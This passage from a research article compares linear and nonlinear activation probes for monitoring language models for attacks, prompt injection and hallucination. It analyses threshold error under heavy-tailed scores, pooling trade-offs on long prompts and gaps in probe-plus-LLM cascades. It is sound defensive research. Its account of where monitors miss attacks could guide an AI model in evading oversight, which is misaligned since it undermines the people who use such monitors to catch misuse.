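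### Setting the threshold from ranked scores

Once we have a direction, we can score n new concept-absent examples and set the threshold at the k-th highest score. Each score has some share of the background above it, and for any continuous distribution these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The threshold's false-positive rate is the k-th smallest share, so its sampling error depends on n and k but not on how heavy the tails are.

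The average rate is k/(n + 1), and its relative error is roughly 1/√k. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, k is 10 and the relative error is about 32%. In 95% of such samples, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%, whether the scores are Gaussian or Cauchy. A relative error of 10% requires k = 100, or 10,000 examples for a target of 1% and 100,000 for a target of 0.1%. With 1,000 examples, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

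The examples have to be independent. A thousand tokens from ten documents contain much less information about the tail than a thousand tokens each from a different document.

They must also be new, because training pulls each example's score towards its own label. For square loss, Mai and Liao's theorem gives the training score as

(s + κy)/(1 + κ),

where s is again the score without that example in the training set. With no penalty and twice as many examples as coordinates, κ is 1. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with centres 2 standard deviations apart. If we then set the threshold so that 1% of the background *training* scores exceed it, the false-positive rate on new inputs is about 19%.

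### Thresholds from a fitted Gaussian

Another way to set the threshold is to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the background scores and calculate the threshold from a Gaussian with those values. This needs fewer examples if the scores are Gaussian, but heavy tails make the threshold wrong, and the error is worse for stricter targets. In the table, the background score follows the distribution that Lu and Feng use, a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom rescaled to variance 1, and the concept raises the score by 4. The last column shows what the detection rate would be if both classes were Gaussian.

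| Target false-positive rate | Gaussian threshold | Actual rate at that threshold | Correct threshold | Detection rate at the correct threshold | Detection rate for Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.4% | 2.62 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.64% | 5.90 | 2.3% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.38% | 12.8 | 0.03% | 61% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the fitted Gaussian is only slightly off, and heavy tails barely reduce detections. At 0.1%, it allows more than six times as many false alarms as intended. Using ranked scores would set the threshold correctly on average, but nearly all the concept-present scores would fall below it. A better estimate of the single threshold could not recover those missed detections, though adding a second cut could recover some of them, as in the Cauchy example.

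These figures also assume we know the variance exactly. In a sample of 1,000, a single score of 30 would add 0.9 to the estimated variance and raise the Gaussian threshold for a 0.1% target from 3.09 to about 4.3.

Heavy tails also make the detection rate harder to predict. With 10,000 background examples and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, setting the threshold from ranked scores again gives a relative error of about 32% in that rate. In 95% of samples, the resulting thresholds would detect between 76% and 86% of concept-present inputs for Gaussian scores, but only between 0.4% and 11% for the Student t scores.

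## What comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes show

Researchers have often compared linear probes with nonlinear ones, but rarely in a way that isolates the effect of heavy tails. Nonlinear probes clearly outperform linear ones in some studies and do worse in others. Much of the difference comes from how a probe combines tokens, which direction it uses and how well the researchers tuned each design.

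Most of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts, using activations from the model's middle layer. The test data also included long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens when harmless. The designs differ mainly in how they combine tokens:

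- The mean-pooled linear probe averages w·x over all tokens.
- The moving-average linear probe uses a direction trained in the same way, but keeps a running value m_j = ½(w·x_j) + ½m_{j−1} and reports its highest value.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network (MLP) to get a vector y_j. It then averages v·y_j over tokens with weights proportional to e^(q·y_j), where q and v are learned vectors. It has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results.
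- MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with the highest v·y_j of any token.
- The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and reports the highest one.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. Its best designs resembled MultiMax.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted test error |
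|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention, pooled by maximum after training | 1.88% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

These results are among the few near a 1% false-positive rate. On short prompts, the attention probe detects 90% of attacks while flagging 0.3% of ordinary traffic, and the mean-pooled linear probe detects 86% while flagging 1.05%. If attacks are very rare, the attention probe's output provides about 7.1 bits of information per attack, compared with 5.1 for the linear probe.

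On long prompts, the choice of pooling matters far more than whether the probe is linear. Switching the linear probe from a mean to a moving average cuts missed attacks from 99% to 2%, but raises false positives from 0.5% to 14%. The attention probe shows the same trade-off when a maximum replaces its weighted average. In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention weighting flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they say it flags too much on long prompts.

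The linear baseline may also be needlessly weak. When Kramár and colleagues separately tested probes on 12 public datasets with Gemma-2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of only 0.81, while earlier researchers' logistic regression reached about 0.95. They attribute their probe's lower score to training settings tuned for much larger probes. The best attention probe reached about 0.98, so most of its advantage over their linear probe disappears with a better-trained linear baseline. The remaining gap was widest for commonsense morality (0.94 against 0.83) and absent for political news.

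Their main results also leave out a mean-pooled MLP probe, which would have isolated the effect of a nonlinear step. Even that probe might not have corrected for heavy tails, because the network in their formula has no constant terms, so doubling an activation doubles its score. Such a probe can't classify a moderately large activation as positive and a larger one in the same direction as negative.

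### Why averages thin tails and maxima select them

Averaging over tokens thins tails, just as adding up independent coordinates does. If a prompt has n tokens with independent scores, their mean has 1/n of the excess kurtosis of a single score. Averaging also dilutes the signal. If an attack raises the scores of 100 tokens by one standard deviation each, it raises the mean of a 1,000-token prompt by 3.2 of the mean's standard deviations, but the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only 0.1.

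Taking the maximum token score preserves the signal from a short attack, but it also picks up the most extreme harmless token. To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must be high enough that each token in a harmless prompt of n tokens has only about a 0.01/n probability of exceeding it. The table gives that threshold in standard deviations of the token score.

| Tokens in the prompt | Gaussian scores | Student t scores, 5 degrees of freedom |
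|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 900,000 | 5.6 | 47 |

Heavy tails that barely matter for one token can therefore make a maximum useless over a long prompt. Designs between these extremes give partial protection. If scores are independent, averaging 10 tokens equally before taking the maximum removes 90% of the excess kurtosis. The moving average removes only 40% because it puts half its weight on the latest token.

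The false positives on long prompts don't prove that Gemini's token scores have heavy tails. If tokens are independent, a threshold on the maximum that flags 1% of 10,000-token prompts will flag about 60% of prompts 90 times as long, whatever the distribution of scores. Real tokens are not independent, which may be why some of the observed rates are lower. This dependence also makes averaging less helpful, since an unusual topic or programming language can shift all the token scores in a prompt in the same direction.

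### Comparisons on the same activations

Other studies give both kinds of probe a single vector per input, which removes the pooling problem. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes for detecting false statements in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two probes' AUROCs differ by at most 0.005 in ten of the combinations and by at most 0.01 in the other two.

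A linear probe did better than an MLP with a skip connection at detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports mean AUROCs over four layers of 0.964 and 0.897, respectively. But every probe was trained with the same learning rate and for ten passes through the data, which may have favored the linear probe, just as Google DeepMind's settings probably favored larger probes.

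Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied 12,000 answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical questions. One task was to recognise "overthinking", where the model usually answers a question correctly but goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning. Linear probes were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class, and MLP probes did no better. On a second task, predicting whether an answer was correct, a kernel classifier (which can draw curved boundaries) raised AUROC from 0.720 to 0.734. This gain is much smaller than the drop for a linear correctness probe on new data, from 0.716 on held-out examples to 0.610 on a separate test set.

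Choosing a better direction can matter much more than using a nonlinear boundary. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared several linear rules on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three hallucination datasets. The last two columns are conversions that assume Gaussian scores with equal variances. The conversion to bits also assumes equal base rates.

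| Linear rule | Mean AUROC | Bits | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.834 | 0.19 | 17% |
| Fisher's rule with a regularised covariance | 0.920 | 0.37 | 37% |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | 0.952 | 0.47 | 51% |

All three rules have flat boundaries, so the gain of 0.118 in AUROC comes entirely from the direction. The logistic regression also matched or beat twelve alternative designs.

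Lee and colleagues report the excess kurtosis of each class separately, apparently along the difference of means, which most activation studies do not. It ranges from −1.1 to +0.2, so these scores have no heavy tails. In a class of 2,000 examples, a single score 10 standard deviations from the mean would add about 5 to the kurtosis. The class means are 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart, and Gaussian scores with that separation would have AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range they observed. The most negative kurtosis values, however, could indicate several clusters within a class. The datasets are also curated, with matched true and false examples, and ordinary traffic could contain extremes that they lack.

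They also found that removing the difference of means reduced logistic regression to chance, which they take as evidence that this one direction dominates the signal. But this result is guaranteed, because once the two class means coincide, logistic regression minimizes its training loss by giving every coordinate zero weight, however much the classes differ in other ways.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs had scores ten times as widely spread as the rest, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the single threshold missed nearly every case that the best interval caught. Yet the single threshold's score has an AUROC of 0.991, and no other rule could raise it by more than 0.007. So although linear and MLP probes have nearly equal AUROCs on hallucinations,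 they could still differ greatly at the thresholds a monitor would use.

### Polynomial and quadratic probes

A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of coordinates to a linear probe's weighted sum, which lets it use differences in covariance between the two classes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested such probes on whether a word is singular or plural. In Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.919. Adding the square of each coordinate raised this only to 0.920 and increased training time from 38 seconds to 6 minutes. A full quadratic probe took 44 minutes, and at 768 coordinates or more it exceeded the computing budget.

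This test is close to one that could detect heavy tails. The length-divided rule says yes when w·x/(a + |x|²) exceeds a threshold t, where a is a constant. Rearranging gives

w·x − t|x|² > ta,

which is a quadratic boundary that needs only the squares of the coordinates. But ordinary training on balanced data wouldn't find it. If the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, as in the Student t examples, the squared terms get zero weight by symmetry, however heavy the tails are. The training would have to emphasise false positives, and the score would have to be the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

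Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, found larger gains from polynomials of higher degree. They averaged each prompt's activations over tokens and trained probes to recognise harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples. To keep the number of weights manageable, they built each higher-order term from a few learned directions u_r:

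s = b + w·x + Σ_k Σ_r λ_{k,r}(u_r·x)^k, with k running from 2 up to the chosen degree.

The polynomial probe was trained one degree at a time with the earlier terms frozen, so stopping after the first degree gives the original linear probe. On some of the four language models tested, the polynomial was up to 10% more accurate than the linear probe for particular categories of harm, and up to 6% more accurate than an MLP. These are the largest gains among many comparisons, so the typical gain is smaller.

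Heavy tails probably don't explain these gains. Averaging over tokens had already thinned the token-level tails. The optimal corrections for heavy tails also level off or shrink at extreme values, whereas a polynomial grows without limit, so it can amplify outliers that a robust rule would discount.

### Differences between layers

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures the gap between linear and nonlinear readouts at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The task is to predict the next token after prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". On geography prompts, the linear readout was right at most 28% of the time, compared with 100% for the nonlinear one. On sequences such as the days of the week, the nonlinear readout passed 50% accuracy at layer 1, while the linear one first passed 10% at layer 19.

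This comparison is between an untrained linear readout and a trained nonlinear one. The linear readout, the "logit lens", applies the model's own output matrix to an earlier layer. The nonlinear readout adds a trained MLP before that matrix. A trained logistic regression, which is also linear, classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, so the gap between the two readouts mostly shows at which layer the information becomes aligned with the model's output. Billa acknowledges this limitation but still interprets the gap as "genuine nonlinear encoding".

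The MLP may also have learned some answers itself. It got every geography prompt right, but the model's own top prediction was right on only 60% of them.

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* that MLP probes were more accurate than linear ones at reading which way a model should be facing after a series of described turns. They give no figures for the gain, but say that accuracy followed the same pattern across layers, rising up to layer 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then falling. They kept linear probes for their main results because a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself.

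Their task shows how this could happen. Linear probes could read the direction and the angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers. On the first turn, turning right by 90° or left by 270° leads to the same orientation, while turning left by 90° or right by 270° leads to the opposite one. Neither the direction nor the angle alone distinguishes these outcomes, and no plane can separate them if the model stores the two facts along separate directions in activation space. An MLP can compute the orientation from the two facts, even if the model never computed it.

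### Other causes of a nonlinear gain

Heavy tails are therefore only one reason why a nonlinear probe might outperform a linear one, and several others can occur even with Gaussian noise. A concept may occupy two regions with a concept-free region between them, or combine two facts as in the rotation task. It may change the spread of activations more than their mean. The probe may also use its extra capacity to compute an answer that the model hasn't computed.

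*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) shows how much a probe's capacity can matter in models that predict the properties of molecules. Steier took the models' activations for 2,000 molecules and used linear regression to remove everything that was linearly predictable from chemical composition, then tried to recover the average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variance in mass, as intended, but gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, explained 68% to 95% of it.

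The trees succeeded because linear regression removes only the linear trace of composition, and they could reconstruct the target from the nonlinear traces that remained in the activations. Similarly, a nonlinear probe might still work on a language model's activations after a researcher removed a linear probe's direction. That result would show that the information remains in some form, but not that heavy tails had limited the original linear probe.

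### High linear accuracy doesn't prove linear storage

A linear probe's success also doesn't prove that the network learned a linear representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover a quantity from a large enough set of random nonlinear features, even though the network that produced them has learned nothing. This is possible because a weighted sum of thousands of nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function.

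In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, a network received 256 fixed nonlinear functions of two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once the network had about 100 output features. To distinguish this case from a truly linear one, they also predicted the features from the hidden numbers. At a width of 1,024, a linear map explained 99% of the features' variance in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and only about 20% in an untrained network. In two other tests, they checked whether the hidden numbers account for the directions of largest variance and whether a probe still works on a different kind of input.

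They tested six pretrained vision models, which fell between the two extremes. Their standard for linear storage is strict because it requires the chosen quantities to account for most of the variance in the activations. A single concept in a language model would nearly always fail it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the difference of means accounted for less than 3% of the variance, yet linear probes detected hallucinations well.

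A linear probe that classifies accurately is useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't store the concept linearly. How the concept is stored matters when the inputs change, because if the representation is curved, a plane that separates the classes in the training data may misclassify new inputs.

### A sequence of comparisons that would isolate tails

To measure the effect of heavy tails, we would need to change one part of the readout at a time while keeping the layer, token pooling and training data fixed. The table lists the rules from least to most flexible.

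| Rule | What a gain over the first rule would suggest | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction, single threshold | (baseline) | Lee and colleagues, AUROC only |
| Same direction, interval | Very high scores are weaker evidence than moderately high ones | None in these studies |
| Same score divided by squared length | All coordinates become extreme together | None in these studies |
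| Damped coordinates, then a weighted sum | Coordinates become extreme separately | None in these studies |
| Full nonlinear probe | Any of the above, or curved geometry, unequal covariances or extra capacity | Liu, Oldfield and colleagues and others, mostly AUROC or accuracy |

Comparisons should report both the bits each rule carries about the concept, at its best threshold for a stated base rate, and its detection rate at 1% false positives. Heavy tails can affect one far more than the other, as in the Cauchy example. The thresholds should come from new inputs that lack the concept.

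The earlier Student t examples suggest that if all coordinates share a random scale, dividing by the squared length should help far more than an interval. If the coordinates are independent, damping them should give a smaller gain. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, none of these changes would help.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Dividing by the squared length could help simply because the concept changes the length, so we should check whether length alone predicts the concept. We could also repeat the comparisons on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as each class. Any nonlinear gain that remains can't come from heavy tails.

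Published work mainly covers the two ends of this sequence. Kramár and colleagues come closest to scoring a full nonlinear probe the right way, because they report misses alongside low false-positive rates, but they change the pooling and the per-token network together. The squared-coordinate probe in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* could represent the length-divided rule, but balanced accuracy would not show the rule's benefit.

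### Reasons to prefer a linear probe

A linear probe can be the better choice even if it loses some information, because it needs less computation and its results vary less between training runs. With 4,096 coordinates, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while an MLP whose first layer has 100 units needs about 100 times as many. Across 100 random starting points, the best mean-pooled linear probe for Gemini had a test error only 0.3 percentage points below the median, compared with up to 5.4 points for other designs. In the prompt-injection study, the linear probe's AUROC also varied less across layers, from 0.948 to 0.972, compared with 0.810 to 0.955 for the MLP with a skip connection.

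Researchers can sometimes find linear directions with very little labelled data. Saurez and colleagues used the activation for a class name, such as "France", as the direction for that class. In four tests on Llama 3 8B, this direction aligned better with indirect descriptions of its own class than with those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads.

The direction a linear probe finds can also be used to change what a model does, though this doesn't always work. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect statements that a source text doesn't support. The probes achieved F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.97 to 0.99 on news summaries, and adding or removing the probe's direction changed how often a model made unsupported statements. But Liu tried 29 ways of steering with linear directions,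 and none of them corrected the medical errors.

Finally, Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone. A linear probe could also decide the clear cases, using little compute and losing little overall performance.

However, this arrangement relies on the probe most when its scores are extreme. The polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues can also stop after the linear term when its score is far from the threshold. If the background has heavy tails, some of the highest scores will be false alarms that never reach the second stage. A safer cascade would also send unusually high scores, or at least a random sample of them, for review.
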